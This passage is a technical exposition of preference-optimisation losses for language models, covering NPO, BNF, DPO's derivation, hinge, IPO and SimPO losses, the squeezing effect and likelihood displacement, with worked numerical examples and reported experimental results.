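Zhang and colleagues took a different approach, which fades the push on a whole response at once. They start from the DPO loss and delete everything that refers to the chosen response. What remains, scaled by 2/β, is the loss of negative preference optimisation (NPO):

(2/β) log(1 + (π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))^β).

Its gradient is the gradient of the ascent loss multiplied by the weight

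2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β),

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the model and its reference give the rejected response. The weight is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical. With β = 0.1 it falls to 0.54 once the response's log-likelihood has dropped by 10, to 0.24 after a drop of 20 and to 0.013 after a drop of 50. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 however far the response falls, and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

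NPO's loss cannot fall below zero for any β above zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this bound for NPO's greater stability. The probability of the rejected response can still fall, however. In the simple classifier that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the model drifts without limit under both NPO and gradient ascent, but under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 roughly doubles the distance under NPO and increases it a hundredfold under gradient ascent.

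On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues counted forgetting as successful if a statistical test found no significant difference between the unlearned model and one never trained on the forgotten authors. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only NPO and its variants passed. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors passed while keeping most of the model's other abilities. This version answered questions about forgotten authors in fluent sentences with the wrong facts, as a model never trained on those authors might.

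The added training on remaining authors also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this training preserved the form of a good answer while NPO removed particular facts. With a weight of 12 on the loss term for this training, the method passed even when the model had to forget 90% of the authors. NPO's best results came with a positive term on other data. Some other methods train on rejected responses and limit the damage with a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

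In unlearning, the model had just trained on the text it was meant to forget, so that text was probably very likely at the start. In preference training, rejected responses written by other models may be very unlikely from the start, but NPO still gives them a full weight of 1 because the weight depends only on how much their probability has changed since then.

### Bidirectional negative feedback

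Mao and colleagues wanted a push that weakens whether a token's probability rises or falls. Their bidirectional negative feedback loss (BNF) replaces the usual training target, which gives probability one to the response's own token. If that token has probability p now and p_ref under the reference model, its target is

f = min(p / p_ref, 1).

The remaining 1 − f is split among all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The cross-entropy between this target and the model's distribution is the sum, over the vocabulary, of each token's target probability times its −log p. The loss is the average of this cross-entropy over the response's tokens, with a positive sign for a chosen response and a negative sign for a rejected one. The target is held constant during differentiation.

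The push on the token's own logit is then f − p, before division by the response's length. When p is at or above p_ref, the target is 1 and the push is 1 − p, as in supervised fine-tuning or gradient ascent. Below p_ref it is

p(1 − p_ref) / p_ref.

This is the unlikelihood push, p, multiplied by a constant that makes it equal to the ascent push at the start of training. The table compares the losses for a rejected token, leaving out the division by length. The entries for Cringe apply when the sampled alternative holds half of the remaining probability.

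| Probability now | Under the reference | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Cringe | BNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The last row shows a token that was unlikely before training began. Unlikelihood and Cringe barely push its probability down, while BNF at first pushes as hard as gradient ascent. Oddly, the formula also weakens the push to restore a token in a chosen response as that token's probability falls further below its reference value.

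Mao and colleagues trained three models on preference data made from their own answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both in per cent:

| Method | Llama 3 8B, requests | Llama 3 8B, maths | Mistral 7B, requests | Mistral 7B, maths | Gemma 2 9B, requests | Gemma 2 9B, maths |
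|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.1 | 78.5 | 18.9 | 42.7 | 54.5 | 87.9 |
| DPO | 62.2 | 70.5 | 30.4 | 42.2 | 81.3 | 88.5 |
| SimPO | 52.5 | 56.6 | 36.6 | 33.7 | 75.4 | 87.7 |
| BNF | 52.1 | 77.0 | 34.5 | 39.7 | 80.8 | 88.0 |

BNF had the best average rank over eight measures on each model, and Mao and colleagues conclude that it gives the best balance between following requests and reasoning. The individual results are more mixed. On Llama 3, BNF lost 1.5 points in mathematics, compared with 8 for DPO, but it gained 16 points on Arena-Hard, compared with 26 for DPO. On Mistral, DPO preserved mathematics better. A practical advantage of BNF is that it has no settings to tune beyond those of ordinary fine-tuning.

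BNF also works without paired responses. When Mao and colleagues removed one response from every pair, Llama 3 still won 48.4% on Arena-Hard, compared with 52.1% when trained on full pairs. Removing responses also halved the training data, so the missing comparisons may not explain the difference. All these models were also trained on chosen responses, so the results do not show what BNF does with rejected responses alone.

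### Where the removed probability goes

Except for Cringe, these methods change the size of the step on a rejected token but not its direction, so the other tokens' logits still rise in proportion to their probabilities. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how this changes the whole distribution and named the result the squeezing effect. If the rejected token was already unlikely, the step moves probability from almost every token to the most likely one.

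Their derivation uses a classifier with fixed inputs to its last layer, which is the three-answer example from earlier with more answers. If answer l is rejected and the step has size s, the logit of l changes by −s(1 − p_l), and the logit of any other answer j changes by s·p_j. Exponentiating the new logits multiplies each old probability by a growth factor, e^(−s(1 − p_l)) for the rejected answer and e^(s·p_j) for the others. The results are then divided by their total, which is the average growth factor weighted by the old probabilities, so that they add up to one again. An answer therefore gains probability only if its growth factor is above that average.

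Two results follow immediately. The rejected answer has the smallest factor, so it must lose probability. The most likely of the other answers has the largest, so it must gain. For the rest, the outcome depends on the shape of the distribution. When the step is small, an answer other than the rejected one gains only if its probability is greater than

S = Σ p_j² − p_l(1 − p_l),

where the sum runs over all answers except the rejected one. If the rejected answer is likely, the subtracted part is large, and S can be negative, in which case every other answer gains. If the rejected answer is unlikely and one favourite holds most of the probability, S is close to the square of the favourite's probability. Often only the favourite is above that threshold.

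Suppose a model's favourite answer has probability 0.80, the chosen answer 0.15, some other answer 0.04 and the rejected answer 0.01. S is then 0.65, so only the favourite can gain. The table shows the probabilities after one step of size 1 on each loss:

| Answer | Before | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Ascent plus positive term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.801 | 0.639 |
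| Chosen | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.149 | 0.326 |
| Other | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

Under gradient ascent, the rejected answer loses 0.008 in probability and the favourite gains 0.090, mostly from the chosen answer, which was not meant to become less likely. The unlikelihood loss nearly avoids this because its gradient on an answer with 1% probability is small. Adding a positive term on the chosen answer reverses the effect in this example, but only because both terms act on the same distribution. Two long responses share a distribution only up to the first token at which they differ. After that, their contexts differ, and Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing can again dominate.

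A random classifier with 50 classes shows where probability goes when a training step penalises one class. When all the classes were about equally likely, the probability taken from the rejected class spread evenly over the rest. In a second test, classes 5 to 11 were more likely than the others, and the step penalised class 11, the most likely. The probability it lost went to other likely classes, mainly 6, 9 and 10. Penalising class 42, which had a probability of about 1 in 100,000, instead raised the probability of class 11 sharply and lowered all the others, including 6, 9 and 10. The effect was stronger with 1,000 classes, and a language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than that.

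### Squeezing in language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the same pattern in DPO, which takes an ascent step with a variable weight on the rejected response. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses outside the training data, such as rewordings of the chosen and rejected responses. After some training, the log-likelihoods of all these responses and of the chosen response were falling, a pattern known as likelihood displacement.

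They looked for the missing probability by adding up the log-probabilities of the model's top-ranked token at each position in each chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, or passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses only from −130 to −90. The model was putting much more probability on its top-ranked tokens, which may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

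The measurement alone cannot show why probability became concentrated, but two further results point to the negative gradient. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which makes the model's distribution more peaked, made the probability of the tracked responses fall faster. Ren and Sutherland found the opposite effect when they fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the chosen and the rejected responses before running DPO as usual. This fine-tuning made the rejected responses more likely before DPO began, and pushing down a likely response causes less squeezing.

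Two AI judges compared this model with one that had trained only on the chosen responses before DPO. The table shows how often they preferred the model that had trained on both:

| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | Claude 3 Haiku (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 54.3 |

Before DPO, the extra training made the model slightly worse, as one would expect. After DPO, both judges preferred the model with the extra training, though by different margins. The method also doubled the number of responses in the fine-tuning stage, so some of the gain may come from more training on dialogue. The comparison left out degenerate answers, which Ren and Sutherland found to be less common with their method.

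DPO's weighting offers little protection here, because every pair starts with the same weight, even if the model would almost never write the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same problem in models that process both images and text. It traces the squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already tells apart from good ones but whose gradients DPO does not weaken enough.

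Sampling rejected responses from the model itself avoids most easy negatives, because a model mostly generates text to which it assigns high probability. Ren and Sutherland think this is partly why on-policy DPO often works better than off-policy DPO. Another option is to look for the harmful parts of a response before training on it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) does this by using the same kind of simplified model to calculate a score for each token.

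## What does a contrast between the two responses add?

In most of the losses above, the push on a rejected response depends only on that response's own probability. In a contrastive loss, it also depends on the chosen response. The best-known example is DPO, which was designed to solve the older reinforcement learning problem without training a separate reward model. The contrast came out of the derivation and was not an attempt to make better use of rejected responses.

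### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual objective, which is a high average reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model. For a prompt x and a reward r(x, y), the best model is the distribution π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over responses y drawn from π. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

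The sum in Z(x) runs over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and the quantity to minimise can be rearranged into D_KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the solution.

Suppose three answers have reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, and β is 0.5. The exponential factors are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which makes Z about 3.14. The best model gives the answers probabilities of 0.47, 0.10 and 0.43.

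For a language model, nobody can compute Z(x). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible responses of two hundred tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore turn the formula around and write the reward in terms of the best model:

r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

In the example, the first term is 0.43, −0.57 and −0.07 for the three answers. Each value is below the answer's true reward by β log Z, which is 0.57.

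The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for how people choose between two options. It gives the probability that a person prefers y_w to y_l as

σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

A reward advantage of 1 gives a response a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and an advantage of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so β log Z(x), which is the same for both responses, cancels when we substitute the expression for r into this formula. This leaves σ(βm), where m is the margin of the best model. DPO replaces π* with the model in training and maximises the probability of the choices people made. This gives the loss −log σ(βm), where m is now the margin of the model in training.

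The constant cancels only because both responses answer the same prompt. Two responses to different prompts would leave the difference between two unknown constants, and a single response would leave the whole constant. Methods that use labels on single responses, such as proximalised preference optimisation, therefore have to handle the constant another way. The constant also cancels when several responses to one prompt are ranked, and Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of DPO for that case.

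Dropping the constant also loses no information from the comparisons, because adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither people's predicted choices nor which model is best. Rafailov and colleagues prove that in each set of rewards that differ only in this way, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref). Training a language model with DPO therefore also fits a reward model, whose reward for a response is β times the change in the response's log-likelihood.

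Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, derive a similar contrast from the normalising constant of a probability model. They fit the model by maximum likelihood and estimate the constant from a few samples, which serve as the rejected responses. Their method samples the responses that the current model distinguishes least well from good ones, which is consistent with the earlier finding that easy negatives do harm.

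### What switches the push off

Both of DPO's weights equal βσ(−βm). Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(−βm) is the probability, given the language model's implicit reward, that the person would have made the opposite choice to the one recorded. The weights are therefore proportional to the error in predicting the person's choice, and they shrink as the prediction improves.

We can use the three-answer model from the first section to compare DPO's weights with those of two simpler losses. The first loss is the fixed sum of the positive and negative terms, with both weights equal to 1. The second adds the unlikelihood loss on the rejected answer to the positive term. Each answer is a single token here, so the unlikelihood loss applies directly and gives the rejected answer a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is that answer's probability. The table shows the weights at five possible stages of training,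 beginning with the starting point. DPO's weights are shown as fractions of their starting value, with β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation (their usual value was 0.1).

| Chosen probability | Rejected probability | Fixed sum, both weights | Unlikelihood, chosen | Unlikelihood, rejected | DPO, both weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
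| 0.20 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.11 |

The fixed sum's weights are constant, so they don't depend on either answer. The unlikelihood weight depends only on the rejected answer's current probability, so it stays at 0.43 in the second row even though the chosen answer has become much more likely. DPO's weights depend on the log-likelihoods of both answers under both the model and the reference. They shrink when the gap widens, whether the chosen answer has become more likely or the rejected answer less likely.

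The last row shows the drawback of this. The chosen answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, but the rejected answer has fallen much further, so DPO pushes the chosen answer up with only 11% of the original weight. The other two losses still apply the full weight.

In this simple model, DPO and the fixed sum move the logits in the same direction and differ only in speed. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, the margin under the fixed sum grows at a constant rate, reaching 200 after 100 units of training and 20,000 after 10,000 units. Under DPO, the same amounts of training give margins of about 7.7 and 17. DPO's gradient never quite reaches zero, so the margin keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

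Rafailov and colleagues tried the fixed sum on real models, in some runs with a smaller weight on the negative term. They call it "unlikelihood", although it uses log π(y_l) rather than the loss that Welleck and colleagues introduced under that name. It worked well enough on film reviews to be included in that comparison, but on summaries of Reddit posts the trained model mostly repeated the word "when", and they left the method out of the remaining experiments. On the same summarization task, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 57% for PPO. Since the fixed sum and DPO push each pair in the same direction, the difference between their results must come from the size of the pushes.

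### Hinge and squared losses

DPO's loss is one of many possible functions of the gap. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, point out that predicting which response a person preferred is a binary classification problem, and that any standard loss for such problems can replace DPO's. If the loss is f(βm), both weights equal −βf′(βm), so the push stops where the slope of f is zero.

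Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used the hinge loss

max(0, δ − (z_w − z_l)).

Under the hinge loss, both weights are 1 while the log-likelihood gap between the chosen and rejected responses is smaller than δ, and 0 afterwards. The original paper used δ = 1, so the loss stops separating the two responses once the chosen one is 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. Tang and colleagues write the hinge with a reference model, but the original compares raw log-likelihoods and adds a likelihood term to keep the model near its starting point.

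Zhao and colleagues provide a direct comparison between a contrast and the positive term alone. They took a 770-million-parameter T5 model that already wrote summaries of Reddit posts and trained it further on human preferences between summaries. A larger model, trained on the same kind of preferences, judged the results against human-written summaries:

| Training | Win rate (%) | Average length (words) |
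|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| Hinge loss on the human pairs | 82.9 | 41.0 |
| Hinge loss on pairs of the model's own summaries | 86.2 | 38.0 |

Contrastive training on the human pairs improved the summaries far more than imitation did, though part of the gain may reflect their greater length. When Zhao and colleagues trained on these pairs, whose summaries other models had written, the new summaries kept getting longer. They used the judging model to choose when to stop training. Training on the model's own summaries converged reliably. Human raters chose the summary from a model trained this way as the best of four 73% of the time, and the summary from a model fine-tuned on its own best summaries 5% of the time.

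The squared loss comes from a criticism of DPO's assumptions. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a response that wins every recorded comparison with another. The Bradley–Terry model can fit a 100% win rate only with an infinite difference in reward. The best model under DPO then gives the losing response zero probability however large β is, so the penalty for leaving the reference model has no effect.

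Small samples make this case common. If 80% of people prefer one response, three independent raters will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single rater's record is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think reinforcement learning suffers less from this than DPO because it uses a separate reward model, which never fits the data well enough to produce infinite rewards.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets a finite target for the margin:

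(m − 1/(2τ))².

Both weights are 2(1/(2τ) − m). They shrink to zero as the margin m approaches the target 1/(2τ) and turn negative beyond it, so the loss then reduces the margin. The constant τ has the same role as β. Suppose there are only two answers, equally likely under the reference model, and people always prefer the first. DPO drives the first answer's probability to 100% for every β, while IPO stops at 62% for τ = 1 and at 99.3% for τ = 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found the same difference when they trained small models on three answers.

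A fixed target also has a weakness, because it is measured from the reference model's gap between the two responses. With τ = 0.1, the target margin is 5. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-likelihood 8 higher than the chosen one, a model with zero loss still gives it one 3 higher, which makes the rejected response about 20 times as likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model with zero loss still ranks the rejected response higher whenever the reference model favours it by more than 1/(2τ).

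### Dividing by length

A contrast of raw log-likelihoods is also sensitive to length, because every extra token lowers the total. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a response of 20 tokens has a log-likelihood of −4.5 and one of 40 tokens has −8.9. When the shorter response is the chosen one, its log-likelihood is already 4.5 higher, so a hinge loss with δ = 1 has zero gradient. When the longer one is chosen, its log-likelihood starts 4.5 lower, and the loss stays positive until the model has raised it to 1 above the other. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the longer response was chosen.

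DPO avoids the uneven start by subtracting the reference model's log-likelihoods, so every pair begins training with a margin of zero. It still multiplies the gradient of every token in a pair by the same weight, so a response with twice as many tokens contributes twice as many gradient terms.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace the total log-likelihood with the average per token. If |y| is the number of tokens in a response, their loss is

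−log σ(β z_w/|y_w| − β z_l/|y_l| − γ).

The two weights are

d_w = βs/|y_w| and d_l = βs/|y_l|, with s = σ(γ − β(z_w/|y_w| − z_l/|y_l|)).

SimPO has no reference model. The constant γ sets the gap at which s has fallen to ½, and the push fades beyond it. With β = 2 and γ = 1.6, the values for one of the SimPO paper's models, that gap is 0.8 per token, so a typical token of the chosen response is 2.2 times as likely as a typical token of the rejected one. Dividing by length gives both responses the same total weight, so if the rejected response has 10 tokens and the chosen one has 200, each rejected token gets 20 times the weight of a chosen token.

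The table compares how the weights of the four contrasts fall as the margin grows, for a pair of 100-token responses that were equally likely under the reference model. Each weight is given as a multiple of its value at a margin of zero. The settings are β = 0.1 for DPO, δ = 1 for the hinge, τ = 0.1 for IPO, and β = 2 with γ = 1 for SimPO.

| Margin | DPO | Hinge | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
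| −20 | 1.76 | 1 | 5 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0 | −3 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0 | −9 | 0.68 |

SimPO pushes for much longer than the others here, because a margin of 50 spread over 100 tokens is only 0.5 per token.

Meng and colleagues compared the methods on two versions of Mistral 7B and tuned the settings of each. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers:

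| Method | Base model (%) | Instruction-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without division by length | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Removing the division by length lowered SimPO's score by 10 to 13 points, far more than removing γ did. The model then wrote long, repetitive answers. Its average log-likelihood per token also correlated strongly with response length, with a rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO's reference model therefore seems to correct partly for length, but less than explicit division does.

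IPO's finite target did not help on this test, and IPO also did worse than DPO on two versions of Llama 3. Tang and colleagues found less difference between the losses. In a controlled experiment and on a summarisation task, the variants they tried reached about the same quality at a given distance from the reference model once each had a suitable β. Unanimous preferences may matter less in practice than in the theory, because developers usually stop training long before the margins become extreme.

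### What a contrast leaves open

All these losses are under-specified in the way Yuan and colleagues describe, because they constrain the gap between the two responses' log-likelihoods but not the log-likelihoods themselves. Subtracting 30 from both log-likelihoods makes each response about ten trillion times less likely, but it does not change the DPO, hinge or IPO loss. Similarly, subtracting the same amount from both responses' average log-likelihoods per token does not change the SimPO loss.

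In DPO, the reference model might seem to close this gap in the specification, since the derivation began with a penalty for leaving it. But the margin can also be written as

m = (z_w − z_l) − (z_w^ref − z_l^ref).

Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, use this form to show that DPO is the plain contrast between the two responses minus the reference model's own contrast. The reference model's contrast is constant for each pair, so it affects training only by shifting the point at which the push fades. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same objection to DPO and IPO, that they keep the ratio of the two probabilities close to the reference model's ratio but don't keep the probabilities themselves close to the reference model's.

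In theory, enough comparisons would also determine the levels. If the data connects every possible response to every other, the differences determine each response's change in log-likelihood up to one shared constant, and the constant is fixed because the probabilities must add up to one. This is why the derivation of DPO is correct and why its best model is the same as in reinforcement learning. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove for IPO that the solution is unique when the data covers every response the reference model can produce.

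They also show how the result fails when the data leaves out a response. Suppose there are three answers, each with probability ⅓ under the reference model, and the data compares only the first two. With τ = 1, IPO's loss is zero for any model that makes the first answer 1.65 times as likely as the second. Three such models are

| First answer | Second answer | Third answer | KL divergence from the reference |
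|---|---|---|---|
| 0.415 | 0.252 | 0.333 | 0.02 |
| 0.622 | 0.378 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.970 | 0.94 |

The last model almost always gives an answer that nobody has judged. Its KL divergence is almost fifty times that of the first model, so the penalty in the original objective would rule it out in favour of the first. The loss on the pair is the same for both models.

Real datasets are much closer to this example than to full coverage. The Reddit data that Zhao and colleagues used contains 64,000 human comparisons spread over many prompts, and each prompt has more possible responses than anyone could compare. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call the requirement global coverage, meaning that the data must cover the responses of any model that training might produce. Reinforcement learning only needs the data to cover the best model's responses. It samples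 from the current model during training, so if probability moves to an unjudged response, that response starts to appear in the samples and the penalty applies to it.

The DPO loss also contains a penalty of sorts, which becomes visible when the margin is small. The loss is then approximately

log 2 − βm/2 + β²m²/8.

The second term rewards a wider gap, and the third penalises the gap increasingly as it grows. But the third term depends on the square of the margin, so it penalises only changes in the gap, and only for pairs in the dataset. Tang and colleagues show more generally that the regularisation in such losses differs from the KL divergence in the original objective. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO's constraint holds only at the final optimum and doesn't limit the models that training produces before reaching it.

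A model trained on a contrast need not drift far from its reference. A pretrained network cannot change the probability of each response independently, and developers usually train with small steps for a short time. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO models stayed fairly close to their starting point on the chosen responses, even though the loss contains no reference model. They attribute this to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models.

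When Meng and colleagues raised γ in SimPO to require a wider gap between chosen and rejected responses, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the chosen responses became less likely on average. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell as γ increased.

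## Why does the chosen response often become less likely?

Contrastive training often lowers the log-likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses while widening the gap between them. Razin and colleagues coined the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training reduces the preference loss but leaves the chosen responses with a lower average log-likelihood than at the start.

When the chosen response becomes less likely, its lost probability must go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, for example because they have a similar meaning, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

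### One prompt and one token

Earlier work offered several explanations for displacement, including limited model capacity, interference between many training examples or tokens, and the supervised fine-tuning that comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether any of these is necessary. They used prompts that contain a statement and ask the model whether it agrees, so a single token is a complete answer. They fine-tuned three models on the chosen tokens and then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. In the table, a variant is the same word with different capitalisation or a space in front.

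| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "No"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
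| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The size of the drop in the chosen response's probability is a poor guide to the harm. The probability of Llama's "Yes" fell almost to zero when the rejected answer was "No", but the tokens that replaced it had the same meaning. Harm occurred when the chosen and rejected tokens were already close in meaning. For example, training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes". Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO and with models that had not had supervised fine-tuning. None of the causes proposed earlier is therefore necessary for displacement, although each may make it worse.

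One explanation starts with how a model computes logits. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. It also stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the hidden embedding and its unembedding. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This raises the logit of any token whose unembedding points the same way, whatever the token means.

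Suppose each word's unembedding has only two numbers, one for how negative the word is and one for how emphatic. The chosen response "No" is (1, 0), the rejected response "Never" is (1.5, 1), and "Yes" is (−1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is then (−0.5, −1), which is less emphatic but also less negative. Adding this difference to the hidden embedding changes the logits by −0.5 for "No", −1.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". If the three words start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, three such steps change them to about 0.30, 0.0004 and 0.70. The model now strongly prefers "No" to "Never", as intended, but it usually answers "Yes".

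In this example, only the hidden embedding changes. Training also changes the unembeddings, and that change always favours the chosen token. Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO raises the probability of a one-token chosen answer if the hidden embeddings are frozen and the model spreads its probability evenly over a few candidates. They also trained GPT-2, with nothing frozen, to label the sentiment of short messages as "Positive" or "Negative", and the chosen answer became more likely. A one-token chosen answer can therefore become more or less likely, depending on how similarly the model represents the two tokens and which parts of the network change most.

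### The overlap of the two gradients

For responses of any length, the two equations in the first section give a condition for displacement. Let s_w = ∇z_w and s_l = ∇z_l be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-likelihoods. DPO gives both responses the same weight, so a small step changes z_w in proportion to ‖s_w‖² − s_w·s_l and z_l in proportion to s_w·s_l − ‖s_l‖². The chosen response therefore becomes less likely when s_w·s_l is greater than ‖s_w‖². Each log-likelihood's change depends on the other response's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement.

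If the inner product of the two gradients, s_w·s_l, is smaller than both squared lengths, the probability of the chosen response rises and that of the rejected response falls. If it is larger than ‖s_w‖², both probabilities fall, and if it is larger than ‖s_l‖², both rise. It cannot be larger than both, because an inner product is never greater than the product of the two lengths. Only the response with the shorter gradient can therefore move the wrong way, so DPO makes the chosen response less likely only if the rejected response has the longer gradient.

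Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected response often has the larger gradient. One likely reason is that a token's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so responses made of unlikely tokens tend to have large gradients. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses makes their tokens more likely and shrinks their gradients. DPO then makes the rejected tokens less likely, which increases their gradients.

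This would explain a pattern that Jian, Yang and colleagues observed in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (2025) while training a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. The chosen responses became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, while the rejected ones became less likely throughout. Jian and colleagues also computed ‖s_w‖² − s_w·s_l during training, and it changed from positive to negative, in line with the rise and later fall in the chosen responses' likelihood.

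### Words that both responses share

Yuan and colleagues used their GPT-2 experiment to find out which tokens create the overlap. They compared the one-word labels with longer answers such as "Positive sentiment" and "Positive sentiment based on my judgement", where the rejected answer differed only in its first word. The chosen answer became more likely only in the one-word version. In the longer versions its probability fell, and it fell further when more shared words followed the first.

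In a simple model of the process, the chosen and rejected responses differ by one word. The loss has no net effect on the words before it, because their contexts are identical and the upward and downward pushes cancel. At the word that differs, the chosen word becomes more likely. The later words are the same in both responses, but their probabilities can differ because their contexts do. Suppose the next word has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.7 in the rejected one. The upward push on its logit is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the downward push is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the language model treats the two contexts as nearly the same, the net push is about −0.2, and the word becomes less likely in both responses.

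If that word has only one alternative, its log-probability in the chosen response falls by 0.04 per unit step. Where the two responses differ, the chosen word's log-probability rises by 1 if it and the rejected word were equally likely, so 25 such shared words would cancel the gain. This calculation assumes, as Yuan and colleagues do in their proof, that the shared words are more likely after the chosen word than after the rejected one.

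Yuan and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2 agree with this account for single words. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients for shared words were close to parallel in some cases. But the chosen response became less likely even though the inner product for the whole response stayed below the threshold at which this should happen. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the threshold, which is exact only for very small steps, was too loose. The overlap between gradients therefore predicted which responses' probabilities would fall the most better than it predicted whether they would fall at all.

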